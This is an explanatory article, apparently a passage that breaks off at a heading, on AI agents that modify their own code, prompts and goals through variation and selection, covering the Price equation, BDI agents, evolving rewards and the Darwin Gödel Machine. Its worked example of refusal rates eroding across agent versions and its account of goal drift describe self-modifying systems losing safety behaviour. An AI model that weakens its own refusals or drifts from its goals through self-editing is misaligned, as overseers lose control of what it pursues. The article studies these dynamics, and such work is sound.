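# Open-ended self-modification of AI agents through variation and selection

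## Self-modifying agents and the conditions for evolution

Open-ended self-modification is a method of building AI agents in which an agent makes changed versions of itself, a test scores them, and those that do well become the starting point for the next changes. "Open-ended" means that the process has no fixed endpoint and can keep producing versions that are new and worth building on. The method resembles animal breeding, and much of its vocabulary comes from evolutionary theory.

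Each turn of the loop begins when a controlling program, the outer loop, picks a stored version of the agent as the parent. An editor, which may be the parent itself, reads the parent's code, often with a record of its failures, and writes a modified version, the child. An evaluator, usually a set of tasks with checkable answers, scores the child, and the outer loop stores it in an archive with earlier versions. Versions with high scores are more likely to become parents in later turns. After many turns, the archive holds lineages, which are chains of versions, each made by modifying the one before. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code, among the systems that work this way.

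### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. Most current agents are built around a foundation model, a large neural network pretrained by its developer on huge amounts of text. Many agents can use the same model, which itself only turns an input into an output. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, which contains the instructions, the memory, tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and the code that determines when to call the model and how to use its output.

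*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) represents an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where Γ is the control flow, ψ the underlying model, C the context (prompt and memory) and W the set of tools. A system with several linked model calls has a ψ, a C and a W for each call. The foundation model is ψ, and the other three parts make up the scaffold. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that takes the current system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r it received, and returns a changed system, Π′ = f(Π, τ, r). In principle f can alter any of the four parts, but most existing systems leave ψ alone because retraining a large model is slower and more expensive than editing text or code.

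### Self-modification and adaptation

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, instructions, memory, tools, goals or weights (the numbers inside its neural network) and that affects its later behaviour. Ordinary adaptation changes an agent's behaviour but leaves its machinery and goals as they were. A coding agent that meets an unfamiliar error and tries a different command has adapted, and it will be the same agent the next time someone starts it. If it writes a small program to catch that error and saves the program among its tools, it has modified itself. The distinction is somewhat less clear for memory. A saved note that the agent reads before every later task counts as self-modification because it can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code would, but a remark that disappears when the conversation ends does not count.

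Gao and colleagues draw a similar boundary, requiring "a persistent, policy-changing effect", where the policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. They also require that the change arise from the agent's own experience and aim to improve its future performance. The wider definition does not require that aim, so it includes edits that make an agent worse or less safe.

*Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) argues that existing agents adapt but do not evolve. They can adjust their behaviour while running, but developers fix their goals, requirements and capabilities at design time. Robol and Giorgini start instead from a belief-desire-intention agent, an older design that represents the agent's beliefs, goals and current commitments separately. They add a module that runs alongside the agent's reasoning loop. When the agent perceives something it cannot use with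 its present knowledge and goals, the module uses a language model to write new goals, reasoning rules and executable actions. Robol and Giorgini tested a prototype in an environment based on Deliveroo.js, a parcel-delivery game, giving it only a text description of the environment and a few programming interfaces. The prototype found workable goals and wrote code to pursue them, but it was weaker at carrying successful behaviours forward and less robust as the environment grew more complex. The three-page abstract reports no success rates, so it shows that an agent can change its goals this way but gives little evidence of how often or how well it does so.

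### Lewontin's conditions

Whether any of this is evolution in more than name depends on what evolution requires. The usual reference is the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction).
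3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

While these principles hold, the population will change. They do not mention genes, and Lewontin pointed out that any source of correlation between parent and offspring is enough, including culture. His examples include single molecules. In experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube and occasionally made mistakes, and under some conditions the faulty copies multiplied faster than the original. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original strain doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. Selection also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, selection can occur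 in an archive that never discards anything.

The third principle needed correcting. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observed that the trait has to be heritable, but reproductive success does not. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation, even if height has no effect on reproduction from then on. A parent and its offspring also need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from their generations.

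When a single agent edits its own code and overwrites the old file, only one version exists at a time, so selection has no variation to act on and no version can leave more descendants than another. The agent may change a great deal, and may improve, but it changes as a growing organism does rather than as a species does. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for model training. It treats gradient descent on one model, which makes many small weight adjustments to reduce the model's errors, as development. It treats whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon, as the units that evolve.

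Some cases fall between evolution and other kinds of change, and Godfrey-Smith advises against drawing the border too sharply. An agent might keep a backup, test each edit against it and restore the old version if the edit does worse. During the test, two variants compete for one place, which is selection on a population of two. The population might also be inside the agent. Robol and Giorgini describe their module as a cycle of variation, selection and inheritance, although it serves a single agent. It keeps the behaviours that work and discards the rest. Godfrey-Smith would call the discarding alone "culling", which is part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it, because nothing reproduces. If the agent made new skills by copying and altering its successful ones, the skills would form an evolving population even though the agent did not.

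An archive of agent versions meets the conditions for evolution without stretching them. The versions differ in their scaffolds, the outer loop picks some as parents more often than others, and each child starts from its parent's code, so it resembles that parent more than it resembles a random member of the archive. All the versions share the same foundation model, so the model contributes nothing to heredity in this sense and selection cannot act on it.

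*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a population of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong, and was fined 500 for each wrong one, so three errors in a row bankrupted a newcomer. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had a language model rewrite that parent's prompt. In control runs, wrong answers carried no fine and two randomly chosen agents left each round. The main runs have variation in the prompts, reproduction that depends on profit, and heredity to the extent that a rewritten prompt keeps the content of the old one.

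Godfrey-Smith's account of evolution allows for two features of such systems that may look un-Darwinian: engineers decide what counts as success, and an editor makes changes intended to improve the agent, whereas biological variation comes from copying errors. He sees no theoretical importance in the contrast between natural and artificial selection. He also allows variation to be biased towards improvement, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

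Lo and Zhao's mathematical model illustrates how much learning and directed variation can speed up adaptation. In one simulation, the environment had just shifted, and only one individual in ten thousand already behaved in the way best suited to it. Selection alone took 145 generations on average to reduce the growth lost to unsuitable behaviour to 1% of its initial value. When individuals also learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and passed on what they had learned, it took 22. When each generation also produced variants aimed at the new optimum and kept the best, it took 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten. These figures come from a model with two possible actions and parameters chosen by Lo and Zhao, so the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the differences.

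The Hungarian research network HUN-REN, presenting a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, wrote that AI agents may "soon" give rise to systems that meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. The simulated market already qualifies by Lewontin's three principles alone, but it is not independent, because an experimenter's program does all the copying and removing.

### The Price equation

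Meeting the three conditions does not determine whether a population will change, or in which direction. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth helps people reproduce and is strongly heritable (0.74 on a scale where 1 means that differences between parents reappear in full among their offspring), but offspring tend to end up slightly poorer than their parents. The two tendencies cancel exactly, so average wealth does not change. Detecting them requires measuring each one separately.

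George Price's equation does this. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, uses, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the rate at which a version refuses harmful requests. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to children. Fitness, w, is the number of children a version leaves, and w̄ is the average number. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if versions with more of the trait tend to leave more children, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the average trait of a version's children minus the version's own trait. E is an average over all the parents, so E(w Δz) weights each parent's difference by its number of children. The covariance term is the part of the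 change due to selection, and the other term is the part due to transmission, which Frank stresses covers everything selection leaves out.

For the derivation, let q be a version's share of the parent population, q′ the share of the children that descend from it, z its trait value, and z′ the average trait value of those children. The change in the population's average trait is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z). The first sum contains only the changes in shares, and the second contains only the changes in trait values from parent to children.

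In a hypothetical example of how the two parts combine, four versions of an agent refuse harmful requests at different rates, and each child's refusal rate is 0.02 lower than its parent's.

| Version | Refusal rate (z) | Children (w) | Refusal rate of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.70 | 2 | 0.68 |

The parents' average refusal rate is 0.80, and they leave one child each on average, so w̄ is 1. The average of w times z is (0 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 1.40) / 4 = 0.75. Subtracting 1 × 0.80 gives a covariance of −0.05, which is the contribution of selection. The contribution of transmission is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) × (−0.02) / 4 = −0.02. Together they lower the average by 0.07, from 0.80 to 0.73. Averaging the four children's rates directly gives the same result, 2.92 / 4 = 0.73.

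Selection and transmission would each have lowered the average on their own. If the editor had preserved the refusal rate perfectly, the average would still have fallen to 0.75, because the versions that refuse less had more children. If every version had left exactly one child, selection would have contributed nothing, but the editor's bias would still have lowered the average to 0.78 and caused the same loss in every later generation for as long as it lasted. Changing how parents are picked therefore does not correct the editor's bias. For the single overwritten agent, the covariance is always zero because there is only one version at a time, so transmission accounts for the whole change.

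Archives complicate the counting because parents often remain in them. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines fitness in a way that fits this case, as the number of offspring at a later time, plus the individual itself if it has survived. If all four parents in the example stay, their fitnesses become 1, 2, 2 and 3, selection contributes −0.025 and transmission −0.01, and the average over all eight versions is 0.765. The average falls half as much as before, even though the new versions are the same.

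Critics of the Price equation consider it empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, but replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. He values the equation because it defines selection in a fully general way. For self-modifying agents, it is more useful for analysing past changes. Given a record of which version descended from which, and a measurement of the trait in each, one can calculate how much of a change came from the choice of parents and how much from the editing. The next generation needs new measurements because fitness and editing bias may both have changed.

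The covariance also does not establish the cause. Version D might have had two children because refusing less often helped it on the evaluator's tasks. Or it might have had a better file editor, and the low refusal rate was merely carried along with it. With only four versions, luck is also a serious possibility. Godfrey-Smith counts a trait as evolving by natural selection only if differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction. A developer can test this directly by changing only the refusal rate in a copy of one version and comparing the scores.

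## What an agent can change: goals, reasoning and actions

An edit can lower an agent's refusal rate by giving the agent a goal that refusals get in the way of, changing how it judges whether a request is harmful, or removing the code it used to refuse. Agents built on a foundation model usually mix goals, reasoning and actions in the same prompts and scripts, so one edit can change all three, and a developer may struggle to tell the changes apart afterwards. Robol and Giorgini start from a design that keeps goals, reasoning and actions separate.

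### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores three kinds of information. Its beliefs describe its surroundings and itself, and may be wrong or out of date. Its desires are situations it could try to bring about, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the desires it has committed to, together with the plans for achieving them. For example, a delivery robot might believe that a parcel is waiting two streets away and that its battery is at 15%. Its desires are to collect the parcel and to recharge, and it adopts recharging as its intention.

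On each pass through a loop, the agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, works out which desires apply, selects intentions and carries out the next step of a plan. Intentions last from one pass to the next, so the robot does not reconsider the parcel at every street corner. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) adopts the design to give language models this persistence, because on their own they contradict earlier statements, forget commitments and accumulate errors as tasks get longer.

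A traditional BDI agent chooses its plans from a library written by its designer. Each entry gives the event that triggers the plan, the beliefs that must hold and the steps to take. Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren note in *Generalised BDI Planning* that writing these rules takes the designer a lot of work, and that relying on them makes the agent faster but less flexible. Language models can write plans instead. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use them to generate plans for agents programmed in AgentSpeak(L), a language for BDI agents, and an agent built by Lawton and colleagues writes plan templates while it runs. The new plans give these agents more ways to reach their goals but do not by themselves change the goals.

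### An agent that writes its own goals

Robol and Giorgini apply the same idea to goals. Their evolution module can alter three layers of a BDI agent. In the knowledge layer, it adds or revises the rules the agent uses to interpret what it perceives and draw inferences. In the goal layer, it adds goals and policies for choosing among them. In the execution layer, it writes actions and plans as code. They separate the module from the BDI loop to try to keep the agent's behaviour coherent while its structure changes.

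The parcel game behind their test world also serves for teaching at the University of Trento, where Missagia, in *Deliveroo.js*, used it for a course project. Robol and Giorgini do not follow a single change through this world, but their description implies a sequence like this hypothetical one:

1. The agent can move but has no goal that involves parcels. It perceives an object on a nearby tile, with a position and a value in points. None of its rules or goals make use of this information, which triggers the evolution module.
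2. The module gives a language model the new perception, the text description of the game and the agent's present rules and goals. The model returns an inference rule (a parcel is available if no other agent is carrying it), a goal (to deliver available parcels) and code that walks to a parcel, picks it up and puts it down at a delivery point.
3. The agent runs the code. Another agent blocks the corridor and the parcel never arrives, so the module discards the code and generates a replacement that walks around obstacles.
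4. The replacement delivers the parcel. The module keeps the rule, the goal and the code, and the ordinary BDI loop handles the next parcel without the module's help.

The pieces an agent keeps depend on one another. If a later revision removes the rule that determines which parcels are available, the goal of delivering available parcels becomes useless, even though the goal itself has not changed. Such dependencies may partly explain why the prototype had trouble carrying its behaviours forward, though Robol and Giorgini do not identify the cause. They suggest consolidating the agent's memory, reinforcing behaviours that worked and making selection more robust.

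They did not report how many changes the module tried or kept, how many parcels the agent delivered, or how long a kept behaviour continued to work. They also did not compare the agent with one that had hand-written goals, or with one whose module could write actions but not goals. Without that last comparison, nobody can tell whether the new goals achieved anything that new actions for an old goal would not have. The prototype draws on Francesco Vaccari's 2024 doctoral thesis at Trento, but the abstract does not include the thesis's results.

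### Goals in the survey's framework

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Gao and colleagues classify changes by the part of the agent system they affect: model, context, tools or architecture (the control flow). Robol and Giorgini instead divide their layers by function, and the two schemes only partly match.

| Layer of the BDI agent | What the module can write | Nearest part in the survey |
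|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Rules for interpreting perceptions and drawing inferences | Context, or architecture if the rules are part of the control code |
| Goals | New goals and policies for choosing among them | None for the task goal; context for a goal stored as text |
| Execution | Actions and plans | Tools, or architecture for plans that direct several steps |

The language model that writes the changes is in none of the three layers. Goals are harder to place because Gao and colleagues formally define them as part of the environment, which contains a set of possible goals and a reward function that depends on the goal. Each goal is a task, such as a user's query. The self-evolving strategy f changes the agent system Π but not the goals or the reward function. A separate utility function U scores how well the system does on each task, and the aim is to find the f that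 maximizes the total score over all tasks.

An agent can still write a goal into its prompt or memory, and the survey would count this as a change of context. For example, a coding agent might replace the instruction "finish quickly" with "test every change". If the agent then solves more tasks, its score on U rises and the change counts as an improvement. The agent has not changed how U is defined, so the new instruction is a means to the same goal.

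### The standard for judging a new goal

When an agent gets a new tool, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same task and see which does better. A new goal can change what "better" means. Suppose a delivery agent tries to deliver as many parcels as possible, and delivers ten in an hour, worth 2 points each. It then adopts the goal of delivering as much value as possible, and delivers four parcels worth 9 points each. The change was a failure by the old goal, because deliveries fell from ten to four, but a success by the new one, because the value delivered rose from 20 points to 36. More testing would not show whether the change was an improvement, because that depends on which goal is used to judge the results.

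Robol and Giorgini's module keeps "successful" behaviours, but they do not define success. In a delivery game, points are an obvious measure. For an agent with no such score, the standard might come from its present goals or from whether it survives.

A score fixed from outside is the simplest standard, because it allows any two versions of an agent to be compared, whatever their goals. It also limits how far those goals can change, since the agent can rewrite its stated goals but only those that raise the score will last. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, objects that nobody can write down the right score in advance for an open-ended world. An animal in an ecosystem pursues several ends at once, its circumstances change, and no single measure of its success is likely to exist. A fixed score may therefore reward the wrong behaviour in unforeseen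 situations. Rewarding novelty does not avoid the problem, because someone has still decided that exploring matters most, and the agent may give up a useful behaviour just because another is newer.

An agent can also judge a new goal by the goals it already has. *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling a four-legged robot that works partly in this way. The user describes a personality in ordinary language, such as a relaxed companion that prefers resting but responds warmly to people. At the end of each day, a language model summarises the robot's records of the day, evaluates the outcomes against the personality and the current goals, and writes goals for the next day. It also adjusts the robot's reward function, for instance by giving more weight to rest or adding a penalty for exploring on a low battery. The robot acts on the sum of this internal reward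 and an external one for events such as reaching a destination.

Liu and colleagues deployed the robot in a multi-floor office building and compared five personalities. The robot covered more ground with exploratory personalities and settled into revisiting the same places with conservative ones. Daily reflection improved the match between its behaviour and its personality. This is good evidence that a fixed description can keep changing goals consistent, but weaker evidence that the goals were worth having, because the study judged the goals by the same personality that shaped them.

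If the user's description could change too, each new set of goals would only have to be acceptable by the standard of the previous set. An agent that tolerates small losses by its current standard could then move far from its original goals without making any change that looked large at the time. This gradual departure of an agent or lineage from the goals it started with is called goal drift. Theorists of rational agents have argued that an agent that tolerated no losses would have the opposite problem, because it would usually protect its current goals from change.

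Liu and colleagues count their system as open-ended if it generates an unlimited sequence of different goals and never repeats the resulting behaviour. This test is too easy if open-endedness means producing things worth building on. A robot that set out to visit the kitchen once, then twice, then three times, and so on, would pass. Also, no finite experiment can show that the sequence will continue.

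### Goals selected by survival

Selection by survival might avoid relying on either a fixed score or the agent's own verdict. Agents pursue whatever goals they have, and goals that help them last long enough to reproduce become common. This sometimes differs little from using an outside score. In the simulated market of arithmetic agents, for instance, the experimenter set the fines that bankrupted them. Simulations of artificial animals come closer to having no score, because their designers write the physics of the world but do not rate the animals' behaviour.

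*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulated world in which creatures looked for plants to eat, avoided predators and reproduced when they had enough energy. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the creature's situation with a single number, based on what it perceived, and stayed the same throughout its life. The action network determined its moves and could learn. Learning made a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. Each creature therefore learned to satisfy a standard it was born with, and selection acted on that standard across generations.

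In Ackley and Littman's simulations, populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that did only one. A creature with a useful way of evaluating its situation could learn suitable behaviour during its lifetime instead of inheriting every move. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

The long run also showed how selection can stop maintaining a goal. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993), a review of the field, reports that the creatures' genes for evaluating food changed slowly at first, which suggests that selection was removing harmful mutations in them. Later these genes changed faster, while the genes for food-related actions became more stable. By then the creatures were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it, so a faulty evaluation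 of food did them less harm. Selection preserves a goal only while behaviour depends on it, so an agent that acts well out of habit may have lost the goal it would need if its surroundings changed.

#### Rewards that change between generations

In Ackley and Littman's world, evaluations changed only through mutation and recombination. Bailey let experience alter them as well. His simulated animals, called Ents, live for up to about 200 seconds at the start of the experiments, eat plants and one another, and reproduce when two of them touch and at least one is ready to. Their reward at each moment is

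R = f·θ_food + b·θ_offspring + p·θ_pain + Σ ΔC_j·θ_j

where f is the amount of food eaten, b the number of offspring produced, p the pain suffered and ΔC_j the change in the Ent's stock of each of four currencies, one of which is coins. Each θ is a coefficient that determines how much the Ent gains or loses from that item. Bailey chose the initial values by trial and error: 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain and 0.3 for each coin.

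An Ent inherits its mother's coefficients and her expected total of each kind of reward by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its total for each kind of reward with the expected total. If its total is higher, the coefficient and the expected total for that kind both go up by a fixed step; if it is lower, both go down. Its offspring inherits the updated values. The pain coefficient never changes, which gives the others a fixed reference point.

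Bailey included coins as a deliberate trap, since they have no use but collecting them takes time that an Ent could spend eating or mating. In preliminary runs with fixed behaviour, up to 30 new coins every 10 seconds did not affect populations, but 50 or more always made them collapse. He then started the supply at 10 coins, raised it steadily to 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, and let the runs continue for up to 20,000. He varied whether the Ents could learn, whether their coefficients could change, and whether their bodies (size, lifespan, energy reserves and similar traits) could evolve.

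| What could change | Populations surviving the slower rise | Populations surviving the faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by more than half but never prevented it, because the Ents were getting better at a harmful activity. With changing rewards, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the populations that survived. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer passed up food or mates for them. This is fairly strong evidence that a population can abandon a harmful goal without anyone telling it to.

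The mechanism is less straightforward than selection among Ents with different goals. All Ents share one neural network for choosing actions, and Bailey's list of its inputs does not include the Ent's own coefficients, so a low coefficient for coins does not itself make an Ent collect fewer coins than its neighbours. Some Ents happened to collect fewer, had more offspring on average and passed on lower coefficients. The shared network then learned from the rewards of the whole population. Bailey describes the result as effectively a majority vote. In the Price equation, much of the fall in the coefficient probably belongs to the transmission term, because it comes from the changes that mothers make at each birth. The mothers' rule does not favour survival on its own, because it raises the reward for anything they have collected more of than expected. Some lineages came to value coins more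 before they died out.

The table also shows how easily this standard can fail. When bodies could evolve as well, every population died under the faster rise, apparently because harmful combinations of traits reduced the population before the rewards had adjusted. In another experiment, coins became poisons that drained energy and made reproduction less likely. Nine of 12 populations survived a weak poison whose supply rose slowly, while none of 12 survived a strong one whose supply rose quickly. Since strength and speed changed together, the comparison does not separate their effects. Survival corrects a goal only after the goal has done damage, so a population can die out before its goals are corrected.

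When coins became vitamins that provided energy and made reproduction more likely, all 12 populations survived and their coefficient for vitamins rose to the maximum of 1. The coefficient for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, and the Ents ate much less ordinary food. Bailey did not test what would happen if the vitamins ran out, but such a population would start with little reason to eat anything else.

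Bailey's method can change the weights of existing goals but cannot create new ones. In a further experiment, he trained Ents in a world without coins or vitamins and set the coefficient for collecting them close to zero. When vitamins appeared, the coefficient rose to its maximum; when useless coins appeared instead, it stayed near zero. But the reward function had to include the term for collecting them from the start, and Bailey leaves open how an agent might add a term for something its designer had not anticipated. Robol and Giorgini's module can write a goal for an unfamiliar object, but they have no comparable test of whether the goal is good.

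Even a complete list of the coefficients might not reveal what survival had selected for. Bailey imagines a population in which the reward for food rises to the maximum and all others fall. Heavy eating might have helped because it starved out another species that competed with the Ents for space, in which case any other way of removing the competitor would have worked as well. An observer would still conclude that food had become the most important factor in survival.

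## Selection: which versions survive to be modified again

Bailey's Ents lived or died depending on events in their simulated world. Most agents built on foundation models have no such world, and the outer loop selects among them almost entirely by test score. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

Half of the name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Such proofs are infeasible for practical agents. For example, whether a new search tool helps a coding agent depends on how well the underlying model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Since a search guided by tests can reach a dead end, they also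 kept an archive of earlier versions to branch from.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The process starts with one simple coding agent, whose foundation model stays unchanged during the run. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

In each iteration, the outer loop picks a parent and then a problem from the parent's test results, usually a task the parent failed. On one of the two benchmarks, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), it draws the task at random from the parent's failures. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the failed attempt, the agent's code and the results of the hidden tests. It then proposes one improvement that should help on any project, and the parent makes the change in a copy of its own code. The outer loop adds the resulting child to the archive if the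 child runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise, the outer loop discards it.

The parent edits its own code, but its failures are diagnosed by o1, which stays the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. They see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

Most of the testing used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Running 60 of these tasks cost about $350, so evaluation happens in stages. Every child gets 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code get 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. The scores of weaker versions are therefore less reliable. If a version's true success rate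 is 50%, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200.

On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children met the entry requirement of still being able to edit code. This requirement removes broken versions but does not rank the rest. Most of the selection among working versions happens when the outer loop picks parents.

### The parent-selection rule

Each version has a score α between 0 and 1 and a number n of working children. Its weight is

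w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The part containing α is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at a score of 0.5. Dividing by 1 + n lowers the weight of versions that already have children. The rule excludes versions with perfect scores, but every other version in the archive has some chance.

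In a hypothetical archive of three versions, the rule works out as follows:

| Version | Score (α) | Working children (n) | Sigmoid of score | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 47% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 51% |
| C | 0.20 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.009 | 2% |

B solves fewer tasks than A but is slightly more likely to become a parent, because it has no children yet. Suppose the outer loop picks B, and B produces a working child that scores 0.45. B's weight halves, and the child enters with a weight of 0.378. The chances of being picked are now 49% for the child, 32% for A, 17% for B and 1% for C.

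The discount also limits how far one version can dominate. When neither A nor C has children, the sigmoid makes A about ten times as likely as C to be a parent. Over a very long run, however, A would have only about three times as many children as C, because each new child makes the next one less likely. The number of children grows roughly with the square root of the sigmoid, assuming that both versions stay in the archive equally long and produce working children equally often. In the Price equation, the discount weakens the covariance between score and number of children. Traits that affect neither the score nor the ability to edit code, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, have no direct effect on selection.

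*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) also applies the discount, to agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs. Its count of children includes those still waiting for evaluation, which keeps one version from being selected many times before its first results arrive.

### Results and ablations

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, with one child per iteration, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

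The smaller gain on the full set shows a general problem with selection by test score. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, and the versions may also have adapted to the 50 tasks. Those tasks were probably not easier to begin with, since the starting agent did about equally well on both sets. The full-set figure is the better estimate of what the agent can do.

The best SWE-bench version had gained a tool that could view selected lines and replace individual passages instead of whole files. This version also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot version transferred less well, gaining just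 over one point on each of two Claude models.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with parts removed or replaced:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent edits every version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

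Without the archive, a bad change becomes the starting point for all later versions, and the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. Always returning to the best version recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost by removing the archive on SWE-bench, and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. More than half of the archive's benefit therefore came from being able to go back after a bad change. The rest, about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, came from modifying weaker versions too.

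These differences are less certain than they look. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for each reduced system. The full system's SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, whereas the runs without an archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 each. All had the same number of iterations, but the full system produced more working versions, which probably led to more testing. The gap might be smaller with equal budgets.

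### The state of the approach in late 2026

The DGM's scores are now out of date because the models behind them are old. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks and a starting agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 52.0% before any modification, more than the DGM's best version. After ten generations of two children each, their best version solved 72.1%. On the full Polyglot set, with a slightly newer DeepSeek model, the score rose from 65.1% to 96.7%. A simple scaffold evidently solves many more tasks with a better model, but changing the scaffold can still add 20 to 30 points. Polyglot now leaves little room for improvement, so it is becoming less useful for comparing these systems.

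Researchers have also applied the approach beyond programming. When an agent's task is to write code, a better score suggests that it will also be better at editing itself, and the DGM relies on this. An agent that gets better at poetry may be no better at editing its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes changes. The agents improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, including on test tasks they had not seen. Parent selection stayed fixed in the main experiments, though the researchers also tried improving it automatically in a preliminary experiment. They write that these finite experiments do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

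### Why keep weaker versions?

Some improvements need several changes, and the early ones may do harm by themselves. A child might replace one large editing tool with four small ones and score worse because its instructions still describe the old tool. A later edit to the instructions could make the new tools better than the old one. A system that always modified its best version would probably never reach that edit.

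In the lineage of the DGM's best SWE-bench version, the children at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants eventually beat every earlier version. The two children may not really have been worse, since a small drop could be due to chance. Keeping them would be sensible either way, because discarding them would have removed either useful steps toward better versions or good versions that scored low by chance.

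The disadvantage is that most weak versions never lead to strong ones, and every child made from a weak version uses money that could have gone to a stronger parent. A better rule would identify the promising weak versions. Developers have tried to do this by looking at a version's descendants and at how its abilities differ from those of other versions.

### Judging a version by its descendants

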